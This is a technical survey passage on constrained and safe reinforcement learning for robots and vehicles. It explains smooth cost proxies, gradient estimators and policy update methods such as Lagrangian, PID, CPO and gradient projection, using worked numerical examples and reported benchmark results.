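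Engineers also use log-sum-exp to replace a maximum over time. *Method for Constrained Computational Guidance and Control with Application to Hypersonic Entry* (2026) does this for a continuous flight path by replacing the sum with an integral. Over many time steps, dividing the sum by the number of entries changes the result substantially. For a run of 1,000 steps with a single violation of 0.5, at sharpness 10, this averaged form gives 0.014, which hides the violation. The plain sum gives 0.70, but it also gives 0.69 for a run with no violation. The two forms have the same gradient because they differ only by a constant, but a designer who compares either with a limit will misjudge the run.

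*SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) analyses a case where this error makes a violation look like success. For a rule such as "hold the glass until it is over the table", the score is a maximum over the possible moments of completion, and it is positive when the robot has kept the rule. The plain log-sum-exp exceeds the true maximum by at least $\log n/\vartheta$ when $n$ moments tie for it. If the robot drops the glass early, all the later moments can tie. With 100 moments tied at −0.3 and a sharpness of $\vartheta = 10$, the excess is 0.46, so the smoothed score is +0.16 and the run appears to have kept the rule.

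The fourth step of the CAF squashes $H$ into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s(x) = 1 - e^{-\varpi H(x)}.$$

This stops one very large violation from dominating a batch, but it also compresses differences in severity. With $\varpi = 1$, $H$ values of 3 and 10 become 0.95 and 1.00, while with $\varpi = 0.1$ they become 0.26 and 0.63. A designer who cares how bad a crash is should therefore choose a small $\varpi$.

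### Carrying the signal back in time

The signal $s$ describes only the present state. It is still close to zero while the car approaches the obstacle too fast to stop, which is when a change of action matters most. Hao and colleagues therefore define the CAF as a discounted sum over the rest of the run:

$$F^\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t w_t\, s(x_t)\Big], \qquad w_0 = 1,\quad w_{t+1} = w_t\,(1 - s(x_t)).$$

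One way to read the weight $w_t$ is as the chance of having survived so far, if each step ended the run with probability $s$. Written out, the sum is $s_0 + \gamma(1-s_0)\big[s_1 + \gamma(1-s_1)s_2 + \cdots\big]$, and the bracket is the same sum started one step later. This gives a *Bellman recursion*, an equation that links the value of a state to the value of the next one:

$$F^\pi(x) = s(x) + \gamma\,(1 - s(x))\;\mathbb{E}\big[F^\pi(x')\big].$$

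The right-hand side is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, so applying it repeatedly converges to a unique solution, which lies between 0 and 1. With the exact positive part, this solution is zero on the policy's feasible set and nowhere else. An exact cost critic has the same zeros, as described earlier, so the CAF improves on it by providing a bounded signal that rises with the size of a violation.

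The car example shows why the grading matters. In steps of 0.1 seconds, the car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 12 m/s passes the obstacle on the 18th step. If $s$ were a yes-or-no signal, $F$ would be $\gamma$ to the power of the number of steps before the first violation, or 0.397 for $\gamma = 0.95$. If the car instead brakes at 5 m/s² for the first step and 4 m/s² after that, it still passes the obstacle on the 18th step, so the yes-or-no value stays the same and the better action gets no credit. With the graded signal (taking $H = g^+$ and $\varpi = 1$), the better action lowers $F$ slightly, from 0.379 to 0.374.

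A critic network $F_\phi$ learns the CAF by regression. For each step, the trainer computes the target $\hat y_t = s_t + \gamma(1-s_t)F_\phi(x_{t+1})$, using a slowly updated copy of the network to evaluate the next state. It then reduces the squared difference between $F_\phi(x_t)$ and $\hat y_t$. The *risk advantage*, $F_\phi(x_t) - \hat y_t$, is positive when an action turned out less risky than the policy's usual behaviour. Multiplying it by the gradient of the action's log-probability gives an update direction that reduces risk.

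This policy update uses the risk advantage only as a number and never differentiates $s$, so the exact positive part would also work. Softplus adds a mild preference for keeping a margin, but its smoothness is essential only when training differentiates the cost itself, for example through a simulator. The risk advantage also contains the factor $1-s$, which shrinks as a violation grows, so the policy learns to avoid violations better than it learns to recover from them.

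Hao and colleagues tested the CAF together with an update that projects conflicting reward and safety gradients into a cone of compatible directions. In emergency braking from 15 starting states, their policy never crashed, and its task cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum. Of four established methods, one also stayed safe but averaged 39% above the optimum, and the other three each failed from at least one starting state. The learned boundary of the feasible set matched the true one except where training had rarely explored. On four simulated robot navigation tasks, 0.3% to 4.9% of episodes contained a violation. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the CAF from that of the update.

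Another recursion tracks the largest cost from the current step onward instead of a sum of costs. At each step, *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the larger of the present cost and the predicted future peak, then mixes in the present cost with weight $1-\gamma$. This recursion is related to the reachability values used for constraints that must hold at every state.

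### Four ways to estimate the gradient

Mestres and colleagues prove that, for smooth policies, the log-probability formula still holds when the total reward $R(\tau)$ is replaced by any bounded function of the run, such as a yes-or-no violation, the largest violation in the run or a smoothed total. They also point out that practical algorithms usually alter the resulting gradient estimate. Critics reduce its variance but introduce bias when their predictions are wrong. PPO, a popular training algorithm, also introduces bias through clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too far in one update.

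For a chance constraint, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived the gradient explicitly. Let $G$ be 1 if every state in the run is safe and 0 otherwise. If the start is safe, then

$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

The ordinary policy gradient weights each action by the rewards that follow it, but here every action is weighted by whether the whole run is safe. A single unsafe step therefore reduces the run's contribution to the gradient to zero. Early in training, when almost every run is unsafe, the policy hardly changes.

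Late in training, by contrast, nearly every run contributes to the gradient estimate, but mostly adds noise. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from $G$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged and means that only unsafe runs contribute. If 1% of runs are unsafe, this removes most of the noise but leaves only about ten informative runs in a thousand.

Chen and colleagues later replaced the second half of $G$ with a prediction. At step $t$, their estimate multiplies an indicator of whether the run has been safe so far by a critic's estimate of the chance that it stays safe afterwards. A run that fails at step 30 therefore still provides information about the first 29 steps. They prove that this lowers the variance of the safety factors, but the proof leaves out the log-probability gradients, and they offer only an intuition that the full estimate also has lower variance.

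Estimates of the violation probability can also be used to decide whether to accept a policy. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) trains a policy on yes-or-no violations and then calculates an upper confidence bound on their probability. It accepts the policy only if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise returns "unresolved".

For CVaR, the gradient comes from the threshold formula given earlier. At the best threshold $\eta$,

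$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

Only runs whose cost exceeds $\eta$ contribute. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, these are the ten with nonzero cost, and the worst one has 92% of the total weight.

Ying and colleagues applied this gradient to low-reward runs instead of high-cost ones. They updated the threshold, policy and multiplier together, and reset the limit in each round based on the worst recent runs. In all five of their simulated robot tasks, their policies also earned a higher average reward than PPO, for example 3,145 against 2,726 for a hopping robot.

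Discarding most runs wastes data and hides good behaviour, a problem known as "blindness to success". *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every run in training but caps high returns. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a quantile gradient, which can use all the data. Both papers report better sample efficiency than the standard CVaR gradient.

The fourth method differentiates through the environment. If a simulator calculates each next state with a differentiable formula, applying the chain rule along the entire run gives the derivative of total cost with respect to the policy's parameters. In the car example, the overshoot is $v^2/(2a) - 15$, where $a$ is the braking strength. At 12 m/s and 4 m/s², the overshoot is 3 m and its slope with respect to $a$ is −4.5. Increasing the braking by 0.67 m/s², which would be enough if the slope were constant, still leaves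 an overshoot of 0.43 m because the curve flattens as $a$ increases.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) use such straight-line predictions for constraints on undiscounted cost over a run of fixed length. They prove that the error is at most half the curvature times the squared size of the parameter change. In the car example, this bound is 0.5 m. The standard alternative predicts the new cost from advantages, which assume an endless, discounted run. In the paper's tests, the error of this alternative sometimes exceeded the change it was meant to predict.

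On a simulated cart-pole, 4.0% of the updates near the limit broke the constraint with Dai and colleagues' method, compared with 6.0% for the best alternative. On a running robot, the figures were 7.3% and 18.3%. Accurate gradients alone were not sufficient. Two other methods used simulator gradients with a Lagrange multiplier, and 24% and 46% of their updates near the limit broke the constraint on the cart-pole. Dai and colleagues attribute these higher rates to the multiplier's delayed response.

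Simulator gradients are least reliable at contacts, where many safety violations occur. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) explains that sudden contact forces produce wrong gradients and objects that aren't touching have a contact gradient of zero. Softer contacts smooth the simulation, but the gradient errors grow with stiffness, contact speed and step size. The paper's method adds forces between separated objects only when calculating the gradient, so the simulated motion stays realistic. Dai and colleagues instead train a model of the environment and differentiate that, which requires extra computation.

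Some methods mix simulator gradients with log-probability estimates and give more weight to whichever has lower variance. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) warns that this can fail when the simulator gradient is biased. A yes-or-no crash cost is the extreme case because its simulator gradient is zero in every run. That gradient also has zero variance, so the mixture would rely on it completely.

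| Method | Runs that contribute | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, any cost | all with a nonzero cost | sampled runs | high variance |
| Probability of staying safe | safe runs, or unsafe runs after subtracting 1 | sampled runs, optionally a critic | little information when one outcome is rare |
| CVaR | runs above the threshold | sampled runs and a threshold | a few runs dominate |
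| Simulator | all with a nonzero slope | differentiable dynamics and cost | wrong or zero gradients at contacts |

### Where proxy and violation diverge

Discounting can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, and one policy has a 1% chance of a violation at step 10 and is otherwise safe, while another always violates the constraint at step 500. The first has a yes-or-no CAF of $0.01 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.009$, and the second has a lower one, $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$. Training that minimises this proxy would therefore raise the probability of a violation from 1% to 100%.

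The softplus error can also accumulate. Suppose the car has parked safely 10 cm from the obstacle and the run continues forever. With $\kappa = 10$, softplus gives 0.031 at every step. With $H$ equal to this value, $\varpi = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the CAF is 0.39, about the same as for the car that crashes on the 18th step. Hao and colleagues recommend using a small positive value instead of zero as the boundary of the feasible set, but this example would need a large value. Raising $\kappa$ to 100 reduces the parked car's CAF to almost zero but removes most of the warning before a violation.

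A survival-weighted signal can fail to enforce a limit on total cost, because violations count for less once earlier ones have reduced the weight. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a related signal on eight tasks with a limit on expected total cost. The signal often reduced violations substantially, but in a driving task called CarButton, a version with a fixed multiplier either exceeded the cost limit or lost its reward.

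Critics also tend to underestimate cost, which *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies as a key cause of violations during training. One reason is that a policy that picks the action with the lowest predicted cost tends to pick one whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 1, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the ten predictions is then 0.23 on average, far below the true cost.

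*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why critic errors matter more for costs than for rewards. A reward critic can be wrong about every value and still rank the actions correctly, but training compares the predicted cost with a fixed budget. The paper trains several cost critics and uses an upper confidence bound on their predictions, which rules out some safe policies. *Controlling Underestimation Bias* instead stores unsafe states from earlier in training and adds a cost near them. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) predicts the distribution of costs instead of their mean, so it can constrain CVaR.

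These corrections need data that include some unsafe events. In the earlier one-step problem from *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, the cost model misses the unsafe action because its data don't contain the unsafe event. The useful check is *recall* on states that the policy visits, which is the share of costly events there that the model predicts as costly.

Even an exact chance constraint can encourage deliberate violations. The car's reward favours gentle braking, so a policy allowed to crash in 1% of runs could increase its reward by choosing not to brake in those runs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that cause violations to reduce task cost. It instead counts performance only on runs that satisfy the constraint, so failing on purpose brings no benefit. In its simplest environment, this change raised the average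 task cost over all runs from 9.84 to 12.53.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains geometrically why optimizing a proxy can help at first and do harm later. As in the linear program described earlier, expected reward and cost are linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The possible visit frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Inside it, moving in the direction that improves the proxy fastest also improves the true quantity if the angle between that direction and the one that improves the true quantity fastest is less than 90 degrees. At a face, training has to follow the surface, which may make the true quantity worse. The post proposes stopping before this can happen, but doing so requires a bound on the angle and may give up a lot of reward.

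A commenter on the post objects that proxies usually fail because they stop resembling the goal in new situations, and that small errors everywhere do little harm. This distinction fits the proxies above. For a single constraint, softplus with $\kappa = 10$ never differs from the true violation by more than 0.069, so a policy that minimises the largest softplus value has a worst violation at most 0.069 above the best achievable. A critic trained only on dry roads has no such bound on its error on wet roads. Unlike people working with an unknown true reward, designers of constrained training can usually measure the true violation, even when they can't differentiate it. Plotting it alongside the proxy during training shows when the two begin to diverge, at least on the states that the test runs reach.

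## Choosing how to update the policy under a constraint

The trainer has to combine the estimated reward and cost gradients into a single change to the policy. The two usually conflict. A car that brakes more gently earns more reward but crashes more often, so following the reward gradient raises the cost. Training algorithms differ mainly in how they handle this conflict and in whether they try to keep every policy within the limit or only the final one. Only the final policy matters when training in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, but every policy matters when training on a real car.

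We can compare the algorithms using a policy with two parameters. Suppose raising the first parameter increases reward and expected cost at the same rate, while raising the second lowers the cost at that rate and leaves the reward unchanged. The reward gradient is then $g_r = (1, 0)$ and the cost gradient is $g_c = (1, -1)$. A small step $(x, y)$ changes the reward by $x$ and the cost by $x - y$. The examples limit expected cost, but most of the algorithms work with any measure whose gradient the trainer can estimate, such as CVaR or the CAF.

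### Pricing violations with a multiplier

The Lagrangian method moves the policy along $g_r - \lambda g_c$, which is $(1-\lambda, \lambda)$ in the example. Reward changes at the rate $1-\lambda$ and cost at the rate $1-2\lambda$, so a step improves both only if $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 1. Below that range the cost rises, and above it the reward falls. The range shifts as the policy and its gradients change, so the trainer adjusts $\lambda$ during training by the rule given earlier, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below.

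The multiplier $\lambda$ rises only after the expected cost has exceeded its limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and each policy update changes the expected cost by $4(1-\lambda)$, so the cost is steady at $\lambda = 1$. Training starts with a cost of 21 and $\lambda = 0$. After each batch of runs, the trainer adds 0.04 times the cost's excess over the limit to $\lambda$, then updates the policy.

| Update | Cost | Multiplier | Cost with a proportional term | Multiplier with a proportional term |
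|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 29.0 | 0 | 29.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 35.2 | 0.84 | 30.0 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 24.2 | 2.01 | 25.2 | 1.23 |
| 13 | 14.9 | 1.08 | 24.4 | 0.98 |
| 17 | 26.5 | 0 | 24.9 | 0.97 |

In the plain version, the cost passes the limit at update 2 while the multiplier is still zero. The multiplier doesn't reach 1, the value that holds the cost steady, until update 6, after the cost has peaked at 35.2. It keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, and overshoots to 2.01. The cost then falls to 14.9, the multiplier falls back to zero, and the cycle repeats. The policy is therefore dangerous if training stops at update 5 and needlessly cautious if it stops at update 13.

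Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the usual rule as integral control, an engineering term for a correction based on the accumulated error. They add the other two parts of a standard PID controller, a proportional term and a derivative term. With $e_k = J_C - b$ for the excess at update $k$, a simple version is

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_P\, e_k + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big).$$

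The proportional term depends only on the current excess of the cost over the limit, and it falls to zero when the excess is gone. The right-hand columns of the table show the result of adding this term with $K_P = 0.1$. The cost now peaks at 30.9 and settles close to 25. It still exceeds the limit at first, because the proportional term can't raise the multiplier until there is an excess. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, so it can raise the multiplier earlier.

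The evidence for PID is mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after much tuning. In its car navigation task, PID had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran both methods with PPO on nine tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. PID raised the return from 1,841 to 2,798 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, but lowered it from 21.8 to 6.4 on PointGoal, where a simple robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards.

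Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that both versions oscillate because they lag and are sensitive to their settings. They replace PID with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and report up to 74% fewer violations.

Multipliers also need a starting value and a learning rate. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that large values can reduce reward and small ones can lead to violations. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows why a high starting value is not a reliable fix. In two simple tasks, starting at 1,000 kept the policy within the limit but substantially reduced its return. A high value also falls during training. In another task, a simulated ant robot roughly satisfied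 the constraint until about update 350, when it learned to run. The new behaviour needed a higher multiplier, and the cost spiked before the multiplier had risen enough.

Despite these problems, Lagrangian methods are popular because they add little to ordinary training. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites robotics, navigation and power systems as areas that need to balance performance against constraints. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe training methods, found Lagrangian methods the most effective on safety overall, though they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single multiplier with a network so that the multiplier can differ between states, which the next section discusses.

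Belouadah and colleagues' own method, CSPO, keeps the multiplier but adds a correction while the policy is over the limit. To first order, the smallest parameter change that removes an excess $e$ is

$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{e}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c.$$

The step needed to remove the excess $e$ has length $e/\|g_c\|$, so it is shorter when the cost is steeper. CSPO therefore adds $\alpha e/\|g_c\|^2$ to the multiplier, where $\alpha$ is the share of the excess to remove. In the two-parameter example $\|g_c\|^2 = 2$, so with $\alpha = 0.3$ an excess of 4 adds 0.6. If the cost were ten times as steep, the same excess would add only 0.006. The added amount acts like a proportional term whose coefficient depends on the local slope.

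On PointGoal, CSPO had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the cost limit, 23.8 at an average cost of 23.7. On HalfCheetah, three other methods stayed within the limit with returns at least a third higher than CSPO's. Recovery was slower where the cost was steep, taking an average of 6.2 training epochs in the steepest regions for a simulated humanoid, compared with 2.3 in the flattest. The method also depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient, which is hard to get when crashes are rare.

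### Limiting how far one update can go

*Constrained Policy Optimization*, or CPO, has no multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. It predicts the cost of each candidate policy and chooses the best one whose predicted cost is within the limit. The prediction starts from an exact identity. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

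Here $A_C^\pi$ is the cost advantage, the extra cost of an action compared with the old policy's usual behaviour. The weights $d^{\pi'}$ describe how often the new policy visits each state, scaled to sum to one. The trainer doesn't have runs of the new policy yet, so CPO uses the old policy's weights $d^\pi$ instead. This *surrogate* is accurate for small changes. CPO therefore adds a trust region, which limits the average KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities to $\delta$:

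$$\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi},\pi'}[A_R^{\pi}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi},\pi'}[A_C^{\pi}]\le b,\qquad \overline{D}_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)\le\delta.$$

For a neural network, CPO replaces reward and cost with linear approximations and the trust region with an ellipsoid. In the two-parameter example, suppose the trust region is a circle of radius 0.1. If the cost is 0.2 under the limit, CPO takes the full reward step, $(0.1, 0)$. If the cost is at the limit, CPO takes the step $(0.071, 0.071)$, which raises reward and leaves cost unchanged. If the cost is 0.1 over the limit, it takes the step $(0, 0.1)$, which brings the cost back to the limit without reducing reward.

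If the cost exceeds its limit by 0.2, no step inside the circle can remove the excess. CPO then takes a recovery step that ignores reward and lowers the cost as fast as possible, here $(-0.071, 0.071)$. It checks each proposed step against the sampled surrogate constraints and shortens the step if they fail.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the surrogate can be. If the update solves the problem above exactly, starting from a policy within the limit, the new policy's true cost satisfies

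$$J_C(\pi') \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon_C = \max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

The quantity $\epsilon_C$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the excess term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon_C$ reaches about 0.07. The car's discount of 0.95 lowers the multiplier on $\epsilon_C$ to 54. But if any crash has a cost of 1, an $\epsilon_C$ of 0.02 still puts the bound above 1, the highest possible cost.

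The trust region also gives weak protection in rare states, because it limits only the average divergence across states. In the earlier example, the car is most likely to crash after a fast start, but fast starts make up only 1% of runs. If the policy stays the same elsewhere, an average divergence of 0.01 allows a divergence of about 1 in the states that follow a fast start. With that much divergence, the policy can go from choosing an action 37% of the time to choosing it every time.

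Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that ran in circles or collected objects. In the simpler tasks, its cost followed the limit almost exactly, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often overshot or overcorrected. In most tasks, they added a safety margin for approximation errors by including in the cost a learned estimate of the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This almost completely compensated for the errors.

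Later comparisons are less favourable to CPO. *GUARD* found that CPO and its relatives kept reward high but sacrificed safety, particularly on complex robots. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, with a cost limit of 25, CPO's average cost was 27.4 on CarGoal, a version of PointGoal with a car-like robot, and 33.3 on CarButton, where the car has to reach the right buttons. CPO also takes more computation per update, because it has to account for the shape of the trust region.

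### Alternating between reward and cost

CRPO, or constraint-rectified policy optimisation, uses a simpler rule. It takes a step to raise reward if the estimated cost is within the limit, and a step to lower cost otherwise. It has no multiplier to tune and doesn't need to start from a safe policy (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024, *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

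The weakness is that consecutive steps can undo each other. Suppose the two-parameter policy starts at the limit and the step size is 0.1. The first step, $(0.1, 0)$, raises both reward and cost by 0.1. This violates the limit, so the second step is $(-0.1, 0.1)$, which loses the reward gained and lowers the cost by 0.2. A third step, again $(0.1, 0)$, regains the reward and brings the cost back to the limit. The three steps move the policy by $(0.1, 0.1)$ in total, and a straight move along $(1, 1)$ would have reached the same point at constant cost.

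The decision also relies on a noisy estimate. When a batch happens to contain no crashes, CRPO takes a full reward step, however dangerous the policy is.

### Penalties

Penalty methods subtract a fixed function of the cost from the reward. The simplest subtracts a constant times the cost, and its result depends heavily on the constant. In one of Achiam and colleagues' ant tasks, policies trained with a constant of 1 ignored the constraint, and those trained with a constant of 5 never learned to earn reward.

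P3O, or penalised proximal policy optimisation, penalises only the excess cost, using the term $\kappa\max(0, J_C - b)$. This penalty is *exact*, meaning that under the usual conditions the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one if $\kappa$ is larger than the best multiplier $\lambda^*$. But $\kappa$ has to be chosen without knowing $\lambda^*$. In the earlier cost example, $\lambda^*$ is 1. With $\kappa = 0.8$, the penalty is too small to enforce the limit, and the cost keeps rising by 0.8 per update even above it. With $\kappa = 2$, the cost alternates between 25 and 29. With $\kappa = 5$, a small excess causes a large correction, so a cost of 29 drops to 13, climbs back in steps of 4, and drops again.

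Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, smooth this jump. Their method, IP3O, adds $\eta\,h(x)$ to the loss, where $x = J_C - b$ and

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

Above the limit this is the P3O penalty. Below it, the slope falls gradually from 1 towards zero, so the policy has some incentive to leave a margin but little incentive to become ever more cautious. Hazra and colleagues state that the solution is the same as for the original problem whenever $\eta$ is at least $\lambda^*$. If $\eta$ is strictly larger, however, the smooth part shifts the solution slightly inside the limit. In the cost example, the pressures balance where $\eta e^{x/\alpha} = \lambda^*$, or

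$$x = -\alpha\log(\eta/\lambda^*).$$

With $\eta = 2$, $\lambda^* = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the cost settles 0.35 below the limit. Staying below the limit loses a little reward, but may be welcome for a safety constraint.

Hazra and colleagues set the width $\alpha$ to 0.5 for robots with a speed limit and 0.1 for navigation, with a cost limit of 25 in both. The lower value gave much better rewards in navigation, but the policy frequently broke the limit. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 on a simulated humanoid and HalfCheetah also raised the reward and led to frequent violations.

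### Trying to keep every policy safe

A logarithmic barrier becomes infinitely expensive at the limit, so in principle the policy never crosses it. IPO, or interior-point policy optimisation, maximises the reward plus $\frac{1}{t}\log(b - J_C)$. If $m = b - J_C$ is the remaining margin, the update direction is

$$g_r - \frac{1}{t\,m}\,g_c.$$

The barrier therefore acts as a multiplier of $1/(tm)$ that rises immediately as the margin shrinks. In the cost example, it reaches 1 at a margin of $1/t$. A larger $t$ lets the policy use more of the allowed cost, but it also keeps the multiplier small until the cost is close to the limit. With $t = 10$ and a cost of 22, the multiplier is only 0.03. The next update raises the cost by 3.9, to 25.9, which exceeds the limit. The logarithm is undefined there, so the method needs a separate procedure to bring the cost back within the limit. For the same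 reason, it has to start from a policy that meets the limit.

*Safe gradient flow* instead limits how fast the cost may approach the limit. At each moment it chooses the direction $d$ closest to the reward gradient that satisfies

$$g_c\cdot d \le \alpha\,(b - J_C).$$

The solution is again a Lagrangian direction, with a multiplier calculated from the current gradients:

$$d = g_r - \lambda g_c, \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{g_r\cdot g_c - \alpha\,(b-J_C)}{\|g_c\|^2}\Big).$$

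Far from the limit, $\lambda$ is zero and the policy follows the reward gradient. At the limit in the two-parameter example, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the direction is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which keeps the cost constant. If each update may use up half the remaining margin, a cost of 21 can rise to 23, 24 and 24.5 but never reaches 25. If training starts at a cost of 35, the same condition forces it down to 30, 27.5 and so on, so the method can also recover from a violation.

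With exact gradients and infinitely small steps, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it. In practice, training uses finite steps, which can overshoot the limit if the cost curves upwards, and estimates, which make the margin look larger than it is when they are too low. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, IPO's average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on eight of the nine tasks, reaching 34.7 on CarButton. A trainer who needs safe intermediate policies should therefore set the limit below the real requirement to leave room for estimation error.

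Neither method works with a limit of exactly zero. A policy with zero cost has no margin, so the logarithm is undefined. Its cost is also at its minimum, so the cost gradient is zero and safe gradient flow allows every direction.

### Removing the conflict between the gradients

Gradient projection removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Let $g_{\text{task}}$ be the direction that raises reward fastest and $g_{\text{risk}}$ the direction that lowers risk fastest. They conflict when their inner product is negative, and the corrected directions are

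$$g_{\text{task}}^{+} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{risk}}}{\|g_{\text{risk}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{risk}}, \qquad g_{\text{risk}}^{+} = g_{\text{risk}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{risk}}}{\|g_{\text{task}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{task}}.$$

In the two-parameter example, $g_{\text{task}} = (1,0)$ and $g_{\text{risk}} = (-1,1)$. Their inner product is $-1$ and their squared lengths are 1 and 2. The corrected task direction is $(1,0) + \tfrac12(-1,1) = (0.5, 0.5)$, which raises reward and leaves the cost unchanged. The corrected risk direction is $(-1,1) + (1,0) = (0,1)$, which lowers the cost and leaves reward unchanged. Any mixture with positive weight on both corrected directions raises reward and lowers the cost, at least for small steps.

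Gu and colleagues' method, PCRPO, uses these projections to make CRPO's switching less abrupt. With the equal weights in their analysis, the update is $(0.25, 0.75)$, but equal weights make the update depend on the scale of the cost. If a designer measures cost in units a tenth the size, $g_{\text{risk}}$ becomes $(-10, 10)$ and the update becomes $(0.25, 5.25)$, which does little except lower the cost.

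Hao and colleagues call their version *Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization*, or CCPO. It weights each corrected direction by the length of the other original gradient:

$$g = \frac{\|g_{\text{risk}}\|\,g_{\text{task}}^{+} + \|g_{\text{task}}\|\,g_{\text{risk}}^{+}}{\|g_{\text{task}}\| + \|g_{\text{risk}}\|}.$$

Here the weights are 0.586 and 0.414, and the update is $(0.293, 0.707)$. Multiplying the cost by ten changes the length of this update but not its direction. The table compares this update with those of the other methods when the policy is exactly at the limit. CPO's step is scaled to the length of the corrected task direction.

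| Method | Direction | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, multiplier still 0 | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Lagrangian, multiplier overshot to 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 | −3 |
| CRPO | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| CPO, safe gradient flow | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | 0 |
| PCRPO, equal weights | (0.25, 0.75) | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| CCPO | (0.293, 0.707) | +0.293 | −0.414 |

Hao and colleagues prove that when the task and risk gradients conflict, each CCPO update raises the task return and lowers the risk if the step size is below both $1/(2L_{\text{task}})$ and $1/(2L_{\text{risk}})$. Each $L$ bounds how quickly the corresponding gradient changes with the parameters. The improvement depends on how strongly the gradients conflict, although the permitted step size doesn't. As the gradients approach opposite directions, both corrected directions shrink towards zero. CCPO then uses only $g_{\text{risk}}$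 for that update.

The proof assumes exact gradients, which does not hold when failures are rare. If a batch contains no dangerous runs, the estimated risk direction may be close to zero or mostly noise. When its length is below a set threshold, CCPO follows the task gradient alone, as CRPO does after a lucky batch.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use only the corrected task direction and add a pull towards the limit from either side. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, their update, BSPG, is

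$$g_r^{\perp} - \eta\,(J_C - b)\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|}, \qquad g_r^{\perp} = g_r - \frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c.$$

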